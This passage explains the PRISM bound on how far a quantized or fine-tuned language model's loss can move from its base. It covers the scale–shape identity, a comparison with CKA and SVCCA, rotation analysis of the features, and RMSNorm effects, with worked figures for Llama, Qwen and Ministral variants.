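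K_feat is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.46 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.98 for Ministral-3-8B. The same feature movement therefore counts about 3.5 times as much for Qwen as for Ministral, so bounds for variants of different base models are not directly comparable.

### Why distances between tokens give a smaller constant

A more familiar argument bounds the effects of the head and the softmax separately. A change in the scores alters the loss by at most √2 times the change's length, as shown below for the head term. The head can lengthen a change in the features by at most a factor of ‖H₀‖₂, its spectral norm. So √2‖H₀‖₂ is also a valid constant, but for Llama-3.1-8B it is 133.8, about 51 times K_feat.

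Much of the difference comes from the size of the vocabulary. The spectral norm depends on the Euclidean length of the list of score changes, which has one entry per token. If every token had an exact duplicate, the list would have twice as many entries and the spectral norm would rise by a factor of √2, but the largest distance between two token vectors would stay the same.

A shared shift of the token vectors also inflates the spectral norm, although it changes neither the predictions nor the distances between columns. Adding one vector c to every column of the head adds the same amount, z · c, to every score, and the softmax cancels it. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) gives a short formal statement of this invariance for heads without bias terms. With Llama's 128,256 tokens, a shared component of length 0.1 would by itself raise the spectral constant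 to at least 50 (0.1 × √128,256 × √2).

Trained models do have a shift of this kind. Biś and colleagues found that token vectors spread almost evenly around a centre away from the origin (cited in Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). Large scores can make training unstable, so Stollenwerk and colleagues tried subtracting the average token vector after every training step. The subtraction doesn't change the probabilities or the loss.

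The argument for K_feat fails if anything non-linear sits between the head and the softmax. Google's Gemma 2, for example, replaces each score s with c · tanh(s/c), usually with c = 30. Stollenwerk and colleagues discuss this as another way to keep scores small. The weights on the token vectors in the gradient then no longer sum to zero, so a shared shift can affect the loss. For such a model, K_feat is not a guaranteed limit, but the spectral constant still is.

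### From one token to the whole reference set

Let z₀ᵢ and z₁ᵢ be the base's and the variant's features at scored token i, with n tokens in all. Averaging the limits for single tokens gives

|R_hyb − R₀| ≤ K_feat × mean of ‖z₀ᵢ − z₁ᵢW‖

An average distance is awkward to take apart, so Lin and Sun replace it with the root-mean-square distance, which is never smaller. For distances of 3 and 5, the mean is 4 and the root-mean-square is 4.12. This loses a little precision, but it leaves a sum of squares, which splits exactly:

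δ = K_feat √[(1/n) Σᵢ ‖z₀ᵢ − z₁ᵢW‖²]

### Splitting the feature difference into scale and shape

For any two vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b

Apply this at every token, with a = z₀ᵢ and b = z₁ᵢW, and average. The mean squared length of the base's features is ρ₀², by the definition of feature scale. The variant's is ρ₁², provided that W does not alter lengths. Shape similarity is the average dot product divided by the two scales:

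Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ z₀ᵢ · (z₁ᵢW) / (ρ₀ρ₁)

The mean squared difference is therefore ρ₀² + ρ₁² − 2ρ₀ρ₁Ω. Since ρ₀² + ρ₁² equals (ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁, it can also take the form

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖z₀ᵢ − z₁ᵢW‖² = (ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁(1 − Ω)

This is the scale–shape identity. Its first part is zero when the two sets of features have the same overall length, and its second is zero when they match apart from overall length. Unlike the other steps, it is an equality.

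It is also the law of cosines. Concatenating all of a model's feature vectors gives one long vector. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B has 511 scored tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, so its long vector has about 2.1 million coordinates. ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the lengths of the two models' long vectors, apart from a common factor of √n, and Ω is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The difference between the two vectors is the third side of the triangle.

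A value of Ω close to 1 can make the difference in shape seem smaller than it is. An Ω of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and turning a vector by 8 degrees moves its tip by 14% of its length. If the variant's features are also 4% longer, the shape part is 13 times the scale part.

"Shape" includes the relative lengths of the features as well as their directions. Suppose two tokens have features of length 1 in the base, and in the variant their lengths are 1.2 and 0.75, with their directions unchanged. The overall scale is almost the same, so the scale part is close to zero, but Ω falls to about 0.97. Lengthening all features by the same percentage changes only the scale, while any change that differs between tokens can lower Ω.

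The two parts add up only before the square root is taken, so it is best to compare their shares at that point.

### Limiting the effect of the head

The hybrid and the variant have the same features and read them with different heads. At token i, their scores differ by the vector

z₁ᵢWH₀ − z₁ᵢH₁ = z₁ᵢ(WH₀ − H₁)

which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The remaining task is to find how much a change in the scores can alter the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is that token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token. The squared length of this list of slopes is

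(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} p_j²

The probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to 1 − p_y, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p_y)². The squared length is therefore at most 2(1 − p_y)², and the length is at most √2. It approaches √2 only when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token.

In the "Paris" example, the change in the head lowers one score by 0.67 and leaves the others unchanged. The loss could have changed by up to 0.95 but changed by 0.18.

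Averaging over the reference set, again with the root-mean-square, gives the head term:

γ = √2 × √[(1/n) Σᵢ ‖z₁ᵢ(WH₀ − H₁)‖²]

Lin and Sun write the same quantity as √2 ‖Σ₁^½(WH₀ − H₁)‖_F. Here Σ₁ = Z₁ᵀZ₁/n is the covariance matrix of the variant's features (without subtracting their mean), and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences between the heads in directions where the features are large. If no feature vector in the reference set has a component along some direction, the heads can differ there by any amount without adding to γ, because the difference doesn't change any score on that set.

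Even with the weighting, γ is above zero when a variant's head is the base's with the same vector added to every column, although the two heads give identical probabilities. Subtracting the average column from WH₀ − H₁ before taking the norm would correct this, and the inequality would still hold. The correction is probably small for rounded heads, since there is no obvious reason for the rounding errors of 128,256 tokens to point the same way.

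Together, the steps give the PRISM bound:

|R₁ − R₀| ≤ K_feat √[(ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁(1 − Ω)] + √2 ‖Σ₁^½(WH₀ − H₁)‖_F

This is certain on the reference set, because every step holds for the tokens actually scored. To extend it to new text, Lin and Sun assume that the examples are independent draws from the same source and that the loss difference on a single example cannot exceed a fixed limit. They then add a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A long worked solution counts as one example, however many tokens it contains.

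### Choosing the alignment

The triangle inequality and the two limits would hold for any matrix W. The scale–shape identity needs W to be orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects all the vectors together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. Otherwise W could change ρ₁, and the formula would compare the base with a rescaled copy of the variant.

Without this restriction, W could also remove the damage from the feature term. MMLU has 511 scored tokens and each feature vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the variant's 511 feature vectors can be linearly independent. If they are, some linear map takes each one exactly to its counterpart in the base. The feature term would then be zero whether the variant was lightly rounded or badly damaged, and the damage would reappear in the head term through WH₀.

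An early version of Lin and Sun's paper relied on near-isometry, meaning that related backbones arrange their features with almost the same distances and angles. The current version treats the orthogonal map as a choice about how to compare the models and does not assume that it fits well. A poor fit only lowers Ω and makes the feature term larger. This is safer because the comparison must also work for badly damaged variants, whose features may be far from a rotated copy of the base's.

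Lin and Sun consider two orthogonal maps. The identity gives the coordinate-by-coordinate comparison described earlier. The Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of features as close together as possible. It is W = VUᵀ, where U and V are the orthogonal matrices in the singular value decomposition Z₀ᵀZ₁ = UDVᵀ, and D holds the singular values on its diagonal. The best achievable Ω is the sum of the singular values divided by nρ₀ρ₁.

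The Procrustes map gives the smallest possible feature term, but it also transforms the base's head. If a LoRA variant leaves the head unchanged, H₀ − H₁ is zero, so the identity map gives a head term of zero. With the Procrustes map, the difference is WH₀ − H₁, which is generally not zero, so the head term can be positive even though the head is the same. Minimizing the whole bound would require balancing the feature and head terms, and Lin and Sun give no simple formula for that.

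This is a serious drawback for locating a fault. Of the two variants that no output test could tell apart, one has features Z₀M and an intact head, and the other has intact features and the head MH₀. Suppose M is a rotation. With the identity map, the variant with the altered backbone has a positive feature term and a head term of zero, and the variant with the altered head has the reverse. With the Procrustes map, W undoes the rotation of the backbone, so both variants have a feature term of zero. Their head terms are also equal, because the score differences are Z₀H₀ − Z₀MH₀ in both cases, so the Procrustes bound can't distinguish the two faults and places both in the head.

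The Procrustes map is still useful as a second measurement. If it gives a much higher Ω than the identity, the features have largely kept their arrangement but rotated as a group. For mild rounding the two values should be close, because Z₀ᵀZ₁ is then nearly symmetric and the best rotation is nearly the identity. However, small reference sets inflate the Procrustes value of Ω. With a single token, some rotation always aligns the two vectors perfectly, and a few hundred tokens still only loosely constrain a rotation in 4,096 dimensions.

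With the Procrustes map, the mean squared difference is proportional to a squared distance that researchers had already used to compare neural networks. Lin and Sun added the separate treatment of scale and shape and the link to the loss.

### Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits

The Q2_K variant of Llama-3.1-8B is the most heavily compressed Llama variant in Lin and Sun's experiments. On MMLU, with the identity map, the base has a feature scale of 138.95 and the variant 143.86, so the variant's features are 3.5% longer. Shape similarity is 0.7751, which corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees.

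| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scale part | (138.95 − 143.86)² | 24 |
| Shape part | 2 × 138.95 × 143.86 × (1 − 0.7751) | 8,991 |
| Root-mean-square feature difference | √(24 + 8,991) | 94.9 |
| Feature term δ | 2.61 × 94.9 | 248 |
| Head term γ | √2 × root-mean-square score difference | 19.6 |
| Bound | 248 + 19.6 | 268 |
| Measured risk gap | | 0.366 |

The typical feature vector has moved by 68% of its original length, and scale accounts for only 0.3% of the squared difference. Multiplying the variant's features by a constant to match the base's scale would lower the feature term only from 248 to 243. Restoring the shape while leaving the excess length in place would lower it to about 13.

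The comparison between backbone and head is less reliable than the one between scale and shape. Scale and shape share the constant K_feat and come from an exact identity, so their proportions describe the features. The feature and head terms rest on separate worst cases, which can overstate the actual effect by different amounts, so the head's 7% share of the bound does not mean that it caused 7% of the extra loss. A head term of 19.6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.04 across the 128,256 scores, most of which belong to tokens that were never likely answers.

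The bound is much too loose to estimate the loss. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only 11.8, far below the bound of 268. The measured gap is 0.366, which means that the perplexities differ by a factor of 1.44. The bound is loose mainly because it applies the steepest possible slope to every token, including those that the model predicts with near certainty. It is still useful for comparing variants of the same base model and for showing which measurements have moved.

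### Calculating the bound

The following procedure uses the identity map and needs one teacher-forced pass through each model.

1. Check that the base is the variant's direct parent and that the two have the same feature width and vocabulary. Also check that the scores go straight from the head to the softmax.

2. Fix a reference set and use it for every variant of that base. Lin and Sun's 512 examples per benchmark yield very different amounts of data, from 511 scored tokens on MMLU to 52,184 on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B.

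3. Run both models on the same tokens. At each position that predicts an answer token, save the vector that leaves the final normalization, along with the loss. The vector that predicts a token comes from the position before it, and an error of one position here would pair the features with the wrong losses.

4. Calculate K_feat from the base's head. Llama's vocabulary has about 8.2 billion pairs of tokens, so it is best to work through the distances in blocks. The result serves for all variants of that base.

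5. Calculate ρ₀, ρ₁ and the mean squared difference between the two sets of features. Give each token the same weight here as in the mean loss. If the losses are averages over questions, a token from a long answer must count for less in both.

6. Subtract (ρ₀ − ρ₁)² from the mean squared difference to get the shape part, and divide that by 2ρ₀ρ₁ to get 1 − Ω. This is more accurate than rounding Ω first. For a 16-bit copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on MMLU, Ω is 1.0000 to four decimals, but the feature term is still 6.9.

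7. Multiply the root of the mean squared difference by K_feat to get δ. Record whether ρ₁ is above or below ρ₀, because squaring removes the sign.

8. Compare the heads. If they are identical, γ is zero. If not, convert the variant's head back from its quantized format to ordinary numbers, multiply its features by H₀ − H₁, and take √2 times the root-mean-square length of the resulting rows. On long answers, process the rows in batches or use the 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix, which gives the same result.

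9. Check that δ + γ is at least as large as the measured gap. Apart from tiny numerical errors, a smaller value means that there is a mistake in the calculation, such as mismatched rows or the wrong head.

10. Repeat the comparison with a copy of the base that differs only in its 16-bit number format, as Lin and Sun did, to see how much movement is ordinary numerical noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, this copy has a feature term of 6.1, compared with 13.3 for the 8-bit Q8_0 variant and 265.9 for Q2_K.

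## Changes in the geometry of the backbone's features

When quantization changes a model's features, it mostly changes their shape. Lin and Sun found that the change in shape exceeded the change in scale in 355 of 360 comparisons between quantized variants and their bases. A diagnosis of the backbone therefore rests mainly on shape similarity, Ω. This measure is easy to misread, because a variant with an Ω of 0.98 can have lost more than a variant of another model with an Ω of 0.78.

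### What Ω measures

Let θᵢ be the angle between the base's and the variant's feature vectors at token i. With the identity map, the definition of Ω becomes

Ω = Σᵢ wᵢ cos θᵢ, where wᵢ = ‖z₀ᵢ‖ ‖z₁ᵢ‖ / (nρ₀ρ₁)

If all lengths change by the same percentage, the weights add up to 1 and Ω is a weighted average of the cosines. If all the vectors also turn by the same angle, that angle is arccos Ω. An Ω of 0.9765 then means a turn of about 12 degrees.

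Longer vectors have more weight in Ω. Suppose one token has features of length 1 and another has features of length 3. Ω is 0.95 if only the short vector turns by 60 degrees, and 0.55 if only the long one does. Lengths vary in practice. The feature scale of Qwen3-8B-Base is 241 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 333 on MMLU.

An average can also hide a few badly damaged tokens. Ω is 0.97 whether every vector turns by 14 degrees or 6% of the vectors turn by 60 degrees and the rest don't move. A histogram of the angles would distinguish these cases and needs no further passes through the models.

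With the identity map, Ω also falls when all the features rotate together. If every vector turns by 30 degrees, Ω is 0.87 whether they turn as one rigid body or each in its own direction. The Procrustes value distinguishes the two cases. Counting a rigid rotation as a change makes sense because the head doesn't rotate with the features.

Finally, Ω reflects any component that the features share. Suppose every feature vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a token-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If a variant keeps the shared vector but replaces every token-specific vector with an unrelated one, Ω is still 0.9. When a model's features share a large component, a value of Ω slightly below 1 can therefore mean a large change in the token-specific vectors.

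### Ω at different bit-widths

The table shows Lin and Sun's results on MMLU for the GGUF variants of two base models. The angles are arccos Ω.

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B: Ω | Angle | Risk gap | Qwen3-8B-Base: Ω | Angle | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.9989 | 2.7° | 0.0002 | 0.9999 | under 1° | 0.0044 |
| Q6_K | 0.9946 | 6.0° | 0.0049 | 0.9996 | 1.6° | 0.0087 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.9913 | 7.6° | 0.0045 | 0.9991 | 2.4° | 0.0500 |
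| Q4_K_M | 0.9765 | 12.4° | 0.0356 | 0.9984 | 3.2° | 0.0754 |
| Q3_K_M | 0.9414 | 19.7° | 0.0808 | 0.9927 | 6.9° | 0.0274 |
| Q2_K | 0.7751 | 39.2° | 0.3658 | 0.9815 | 11.0° | 0.4521 |

For both models, Ω falls with each reduction in bits, and the largest fall is between 3 and 2 bits. But the Ω values are not directly comparable between the models. At 2 bits, Qwen's features have turned by 11 degrees and Llama's by 39, but Qwen has the larger risk gap.

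This is partly because Qwen's features are 2.4 times as long as Llama's, so the same angle moves them further. The largest distance between token vectors, K_feat, is also greater in Qwen's head. Together, these differences make Qwen's feature term about 3.2 times as large as Llama's for the same small angle. The feature terms of the two Q2_K variants, 223 for Qwen and 248 for Llama, are much closer than their angles. A large shared component in Qwen's features could also keep its Ω high, though Lin and Sun did not test this.

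Ω can differ between variants with the same nominal number of bits. Among the 4-bit variants of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it is 0.9765 for Q4_K_M, 0.9299 for GPTQ, 0.9197 for FP4 and 0.9125 for NF4, which correspond to angles from 12 to 24 degrees. Q4_K_M has an advantage because its file size works out to nearly five bits per weight. Ω also depends on the reference set. For Llama's Q2_K variant, it is 0.74 on ARC's science questions and 0.87 on GSM8K's worked solutions.

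Even for one base and one reference set, a lower Ω doesn't always come with a larger risk gap. In the table, Qwen's Q3_K_M variant has a lower Ω than its Q4_K_M variant but about a third of the gap. A more extreme case is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Its Q2_K variant has an Ω of 0.81 and a gap of 0.014, while its GPTQ variant has an Ω of 0.92 and a gap of 0.409. The small gap may again result from gains cancelling losses, which can't happen in Ω because it doesn't use the answers.

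### Ω after fine-tuning

Lin and Sun also fine-tuned both base models with LoRA for 300 steps on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then measured how far the features had moved on five other benchmarks.

| Reference set | Llama-3.1-8B: Ω | Risk gap | Qwen3-8B-Base: Ω | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.916 | 0.029 | 0.996 | 0.161 |
| MMLU | 0.943 | 0.134 | 0.998 | 0.109 |
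| SQuAD | 0.923 | 1.337 | 0.993 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 0.759 | 2.583 | 0.967 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 0.991 | 0.134 | 1.000 | 0.012 |

On TriviaQA, fine-tuning rotated Llama's features by about 41 degrees, almost exactly as much as 2-bit rounding did. The fine-tuning left the head untouched and trained only small corrections to the backbone, so a method that changes few weights can still change the features a great deal.

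The risk gaps follow Ω only loosely. Llama has nearly the same Ω on ARC and SQuAD, but the gap on SQuAD is 46 times as large. For Qwen, the order of SQuAD and TriviaQA is reversed, with both Ω and the gap higher on SQuAD. The form of the answers may explain some of this. TruthfulQA's answers are sentences, and a model that has learned to write sentences will give less probability to the short phrases that answer SQuAD and TriviaQA questions. One-letter answers, as on ARC, may be less affected by this change in style.

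Llama behaved similarly after fine-tuning on BBQ, a test of social bias. Ω on ARC fell to 0.880, lower than after the TruthfulQA training, and the risk gap was only 0.078. Lin and Sun accept that in such cases the drift in shape had not led to forgetting.

### CKA and SVCCA

Researchers compared the features of neural networks long before PRISM, usually with one of two measures. Both start by subtracting the mean feature vector. Let X and Y be the centred feature matrices of the base and the variant.

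Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA can also be calculated by comparing two matrices of dot products. The matrix XXᵀ has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the dot product of two tokens' centred features. YYᵀ is the same matrix for the variant. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is flattened into a vector. It is 1 if the same tokens are similar to each other in both models.

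CKA stays the same when the coordinates are reordered, or when all the features are rotated together or multiplied by a constant, as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains. This is useful for comparing networks trained separately, whose coordinates have no reason to correspond. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably matched corresponding layers in networks with the same architecture trained from different random starting weights, while several other measures failed to do so.

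The same property is a weakness when a variant still uses its base's head. Suppose a fault reverses the sign of every feature vector. CKA is 1 because the dot products between tokens stay the same, but Ω is −1. In the earlier "Paris" example, the scores of 5, 3 and 2 become −5, −3 and −2, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.844 to 0.035.

SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines singular value decomposition with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The decomposition finds the directions in which each model's features vary most, and the method keeps the first k of them, often enough to cover 99% of the variance. CCA then looks for a weighted sum of the base's retained coordinates and a weighted sum of the variant's that correlate as strongly as possible across tokens. It repeats the search for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has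 k correlations. Their mean is the result:

SVCCA = (1/k) Σᵢ cᵢ

The cᵢ are the singular values of UᵀV, where the columns of U and V are the retained left singular vectors of X and Y. These vectors have length 1, so the calculation discards the amount of variance in each direction. A fault could stretch one retained direction tenfold and shrink another to a tenth, and SVCCA would still be 1 as long as the method kept the same directions.

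SVCCA also fails on small reference sets. With eight tokens and 4,096 coordinates, some weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce almost any pattern across the tokens, so SVCCA can always find a perfect correlation. When Lin and Sun used eight questions per benchmark, SVCCA was 1 to within numerical error on every benchmark except GSM8K, no matter how damaged the variant was. The eight GSM8K solutions contain about 815 tokens, which was enough to avoid this problem.

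### Doubts about the older measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure of representation similarity should change when a network's behaviour changes, and not otherwise. They tested CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance partly by deleting principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and found that the measures had different weaknesses.

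Deletions can be hard to detect with CKA. Suppose a base's centred features have a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others. A variant that loses all ten minor directions has lost half of the variance, but its CKA with the base is still 0.95 because the formula squares the variances, which gives the main direction most of the weight. Ω for the same features is 0.71. SVCCA has the opposite bias because it gives minor retained directions as much weight as the main one.

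Squaring also gives unusual tokens a large influence on CKA. A token whose centred features are ten times as long as the others' adds 10,000 times as much to the diagonal of the comparison as an ordinary token, compared with 100 times for Ω. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) analyses this sensitivity to outliers and shows that one can often change CKA considerably while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same.

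In a study of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA needed about 10,000 images to become stable, and a version that emphasizes close neighbours needed 30,000. Lin and Sun's MMLU set has 511 tokens, but fewer samples may be enough for their comparison because a base model and its quantized copy resemble each other far more than two unrelated image models do. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) warns that a high CKA between two layers shows only that their geometry is similar, not that the second layer simply passes on the first layer's output. Lin and Sun consider how these measures relate to what a model does to be an open question, and cite critical papers and a 2025 survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

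CKA has one advantage over Ω, which is that centring removes the component shared by all tokens. In the earlier example, where the variant kept the shared vector and lost everything specific to each token, Ω was 0.9, but CKA would be close to zero on a large reference set. Someone comparing variants of a model like Qwen3-8B-Base could get the same protection by subtracting the mean features and calculating a second Ω. This second value should not be used in the bound, which depends on the actual distance between the features.

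### Why neither measure fits into the loss bound

The PRISM bound uses a limit on how far the features have moved to limit how much the loss can change. CKA provides no limit on how far they have moved. When every feature vector changes sign, the loss at the "Paris" token rises from 0.170 to 3.35, but CKA is still 1. A bound calculated from CKA alone would have to allow for that rise whenever CKA is 1, even for an exact copy of the base. The same example rules out SVCCA, which is also 1 after the sign change.

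Lin and Sun show that no choice of alignment turns the distance between two sets of features into CKA. After the best rotation, the remaining distance depends on the scales of the two sets and on the sum of the singular values of Z₀ᵀZ₁, while CKA's numerator is a sum of squared singular values, calculated after centring. Singular values of 3 and 4 have the same sum of squares as 5 and 0, but their plain sums are 7 and 5.

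They name a 2024 paper by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams as the closest earlier attempt to connect the geometry to performance. That paper relates the Procrustes distance to how well newly fitted linear readouts can extract information from the features. How well a released model performs is a different question, because the model uses the head it already has.

### Why a large rotation can do little harm

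In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the features changed direction noticeably but the model hardly got worse. They rounded the weights inside the blocks of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, and left the head in 16 bits. They compared the quantized model with the original by teacher forcing on 64 passages each of web text, Wikipedia articles and GSM8K solutions, with 512 predictions per passage.

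The vector entering the head turned by 12.47 degrees on average. The top-ranked token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text, and the mean loss rose by 0.019 to 0.040. Accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 points. Most of that drop came from WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The other five scores each changed by less than half a point.

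To find out what kind of change this was, Chen and colleagues split the difference at each token into a length part and an angle part. If α is the angle of the turn and r is the variant's length divided by the base's,

(‖z₁ − z₀‖ / ‖z₀‖)² = (r − 1)² + 2r(1 − cos α)

This is the scale–shape identity applied to a single token. Over a whole reference set, the two splits differ slightly because a change in the relative lengths of tokens counts as length here but as shape in PRISM. In Qwen3-32B, lengths at the head's input changed by 3.7% on average. The length part was about 0.003, while a rotation of 12.47 degrees gives an angle part of about 0.047, so almost all of the change was rotation.

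The score of a token depends on the angle between the features and that token's vector in the head, and this angle can stay nearly constant while the features turn. In 5,120 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-32B, a vector can turn in 5,119 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads towards a given token vector. Let θ_k be the angle between the base's features and token k's vector, and θ′_k the angle after the turn. Then

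cos θ′_k = cos θ_k cos α + q_k sin θ_k sin α

where q_k is 1 if the features turn straight towards the token's vector, −1 if they turn straight away from it, and 0 if they turn sideways. This equation is exact. The theorem adds an assumption, that the turn is equally likely to be in any perpendicular direction. For a model of width d, the average size of q_k is then about

√(2 / (π(d − 1)))

which is 0.011 for Qwen3-32B. For small turns, the angle to a fixed token vector changes on average by α times this number, or about one ninetieth of the turn. The theorem predicts 0.14 degrees for Qwen3-32B, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.16. Across six other models, the features turned by 5.8 to 21.7 degrees and the average angle to a token vector changed by 0.09 to 0.39 degrees.

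The second half of the theorem gives the relative change in a token's score:

Δs_k / s_k = (r cos α − 1) + r q_k tan θ_k sin α

If lengths don't change, the first part lowers every positive score by 2.4% for a turn of 12.47 degrees, which preserves the order of those scores. The second part grows with tan θ_k. Top-ranked tokens tend to have vectors at a smaller angle θ_k to the features, so their scores change by a smaller percentage.

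However, a smaller percentage change in a larger score isn't necessarily a smaller absolute change. For example, two token vectors of equal length could have scores of 20 and 2, with the first at 80 degrees to the features and the second at 89. Apart from the shrinkage common to both, a typical random turn changes the first score by 1.4% and the second by 14%, which is about 0.27 each. The softmax depends on differences between scores, so the percentages alone don't explain why the top tokens keep their probabilities.

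The rest of the explanation is in a further identity that Chen and colleagues derive:

Δ log p_k = Δs_k − Σ_j p_j Δs_j − KL

The sum is the average change in score, weighted by the base's probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.95, its own change has a weight of 0.95 in that average, so subtracting the average nearly cancels it. An unlikely token's change doesn't cancel in this way, but the token also contributes little to the loss or to KL divergence unless it is the correct answer. When two leading tokens have close scores, a small difference between their changes can still reverse their order, which is why roughly a tenth of the top-ranked tokens can change with so little effect on accuracy.

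### How far Ω can be read as damage

The theorem applies to turns in random directions, but Chen and colleagues say that real turns need not be random. The angle changes they measured are slightly larger than predicted. They studied only single predictions, not the effect of a changed token on the text that follows.

The direction in which the features turn can matter far more than the angle. In the example with scores of 20 and 2, suppose the features turn straight towards the second token's vector, by the same 12.47 degrees as in the harmless turn. Ω is the same, but the second token's score rises from 2 to about 27 and overtakes the first token's.

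Two Llama-3.1-8B variants in Lin and Sun's TriviaQA results fit this account. The Q2_K variant and the variant fine-tuned on TruthfulQA have almost the same Ω (0.757 and 0.759) and feature terms (258 and 261). But the risk gap is 1.14 for the Q2_K variant and 2.58 for the fine-tuned one, even though only the Q2_K variant has a damaged head. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning moves the features in directions that raise the scores of certain tokens, while rounding errors don't favor any particular tokens. Nobody has measured the directions in these two variants, so this explanation is not established.

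Quantized variants with similar angles can differ even more. Llama's Q4_K_M variant had a turn of 12 degrees and a risk gap of 0.036 on MMLU, while Qwen3-8B-Base's Q2_K variant had a turn of 11 degrees and a risk gap of 0.452. So there is no general threshold at which Ω becomes dangerous. Its value is most informative when compared with those of other variants made from the same base by a similar method and measured on the same text.

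The hybrid model from the derivation of the bound tests for harm more directly. It passes the variant's features through the base's head, so its loss shows how much the turn hurts predictions on the reference set, excluding any damage to the variant's own head. The evaluator has already saved the variant's features, and should calculate the loss token by token so that improvements on some tokens don't hide harm on others.

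## Changes in activation scale

Feature scale, ρ, is the root-mean-square length of the vectors that enter the prediction head. Despite its name, it is a poor measure of how large the activations are throughout the backbone. If every activation leaving the last block doubled, ρ would stay the same, because the final normalization would cancel the increase.

### What the final normalization does to ρ

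The final normalization described earlier is called RMSNorm. If x is the vector that leaves the last block, with d coordinates, or channels, and g_c is the learned weight, or gain, of channel c, the features are

z_c = g_c x_c / √[(1/d) Σ_k x_k²]

(The code also adds a tiny constant inside the root, which makes no practical difference here.) Multiplying x by a positive constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so z stays the same. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, calls this re-scaling invariance. Squaring the features and adding them up gives their length:

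‖z‖² = d Σ_c e_c g_c², where e_c = x_c² / Σ_k x_k²

Here e_c is the fraction of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared coordinates) in channel c. If the gains are fixed, ρ can change only when energy shifts between channels with different gains.

If two channels have gains of 1 and 3, the inputs (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give the features (1, 3), with a squared length of 10. The input (1, 2) has four fifths of its energy in the second channel, which raises the squared length to 14.8. The input (10, 1) has a large value, but it is in the channel with the smaller gain, so the squared length falls to 2.2.

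This account of ρ is an inference from the formula, because Lin and Sun report ρ but not the gains or the energy in each channel. The formula applies to their two main model families, Qwen3 and Llama. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes RMSNorm at the input of each sub-layer, and EasyDeL's *modeling qwen3*, documentation for an independent implementation, lists RMSNorm as the final normalization. The Llama code of MindSpore (2023), Huawei's machine-learning library, also ends with RMSNorm. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of open models, found that Qwen3's reference code differs from Llama's only by extra normalization inside the attention step and an optional attention setting.

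Rounding and LoRA normally leave the gains unchanged. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output of RMSNorm lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. A straight line from the centre crosses an ellipsoid once, so with the gains fixed, a feature vector can't change length without also changing direction. For example, when the input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the features lengthen by 22% and turn by 9 degrees. The earlier "Paris" example, in which the features shrank by 16% and kept their direction, would require a change in the gains.

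### Measured changes after quantization

If all the gains were 1, every feature vector of an 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen model would have a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. The actual scales on MMLU, 139 for Llama-3.1-8B and 333 for Qwen3-8B-Base, correspond to energy-weighted gains of about 2.2 and 5.2. Qwen's ρ is lower on TriviaQA, presumably because more of the energy is in channels with small gains.

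Quantization barely changes ρ. Across Lin and Sun's 360 comparisons, the shape part of the squared feature difference was a median of about 7,700 times as large as the scale part. At an Ω of 0.99, that ratio corresponds to a change in length of only 0.16%. The features had not changed at all in the five comparisons where the shape part was not larger, all of which involved 16-bit copies of Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

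Lin and Sun single out one exception, the Q2_K variant of Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K. Its ρ rises 16%, from 273 to 318, while no other variant of that model moves by more than 7.5 on the same text. If the gains are unchanged, the energy-weighted average of the squared gains must have risen by 36%. Even so, scale accounts for less than a fifth of the squared feature difference (roughly 2,000 of 11,400). Shortening all the features to restore the base's ρ would lower the feature term only from 369 to about 310.

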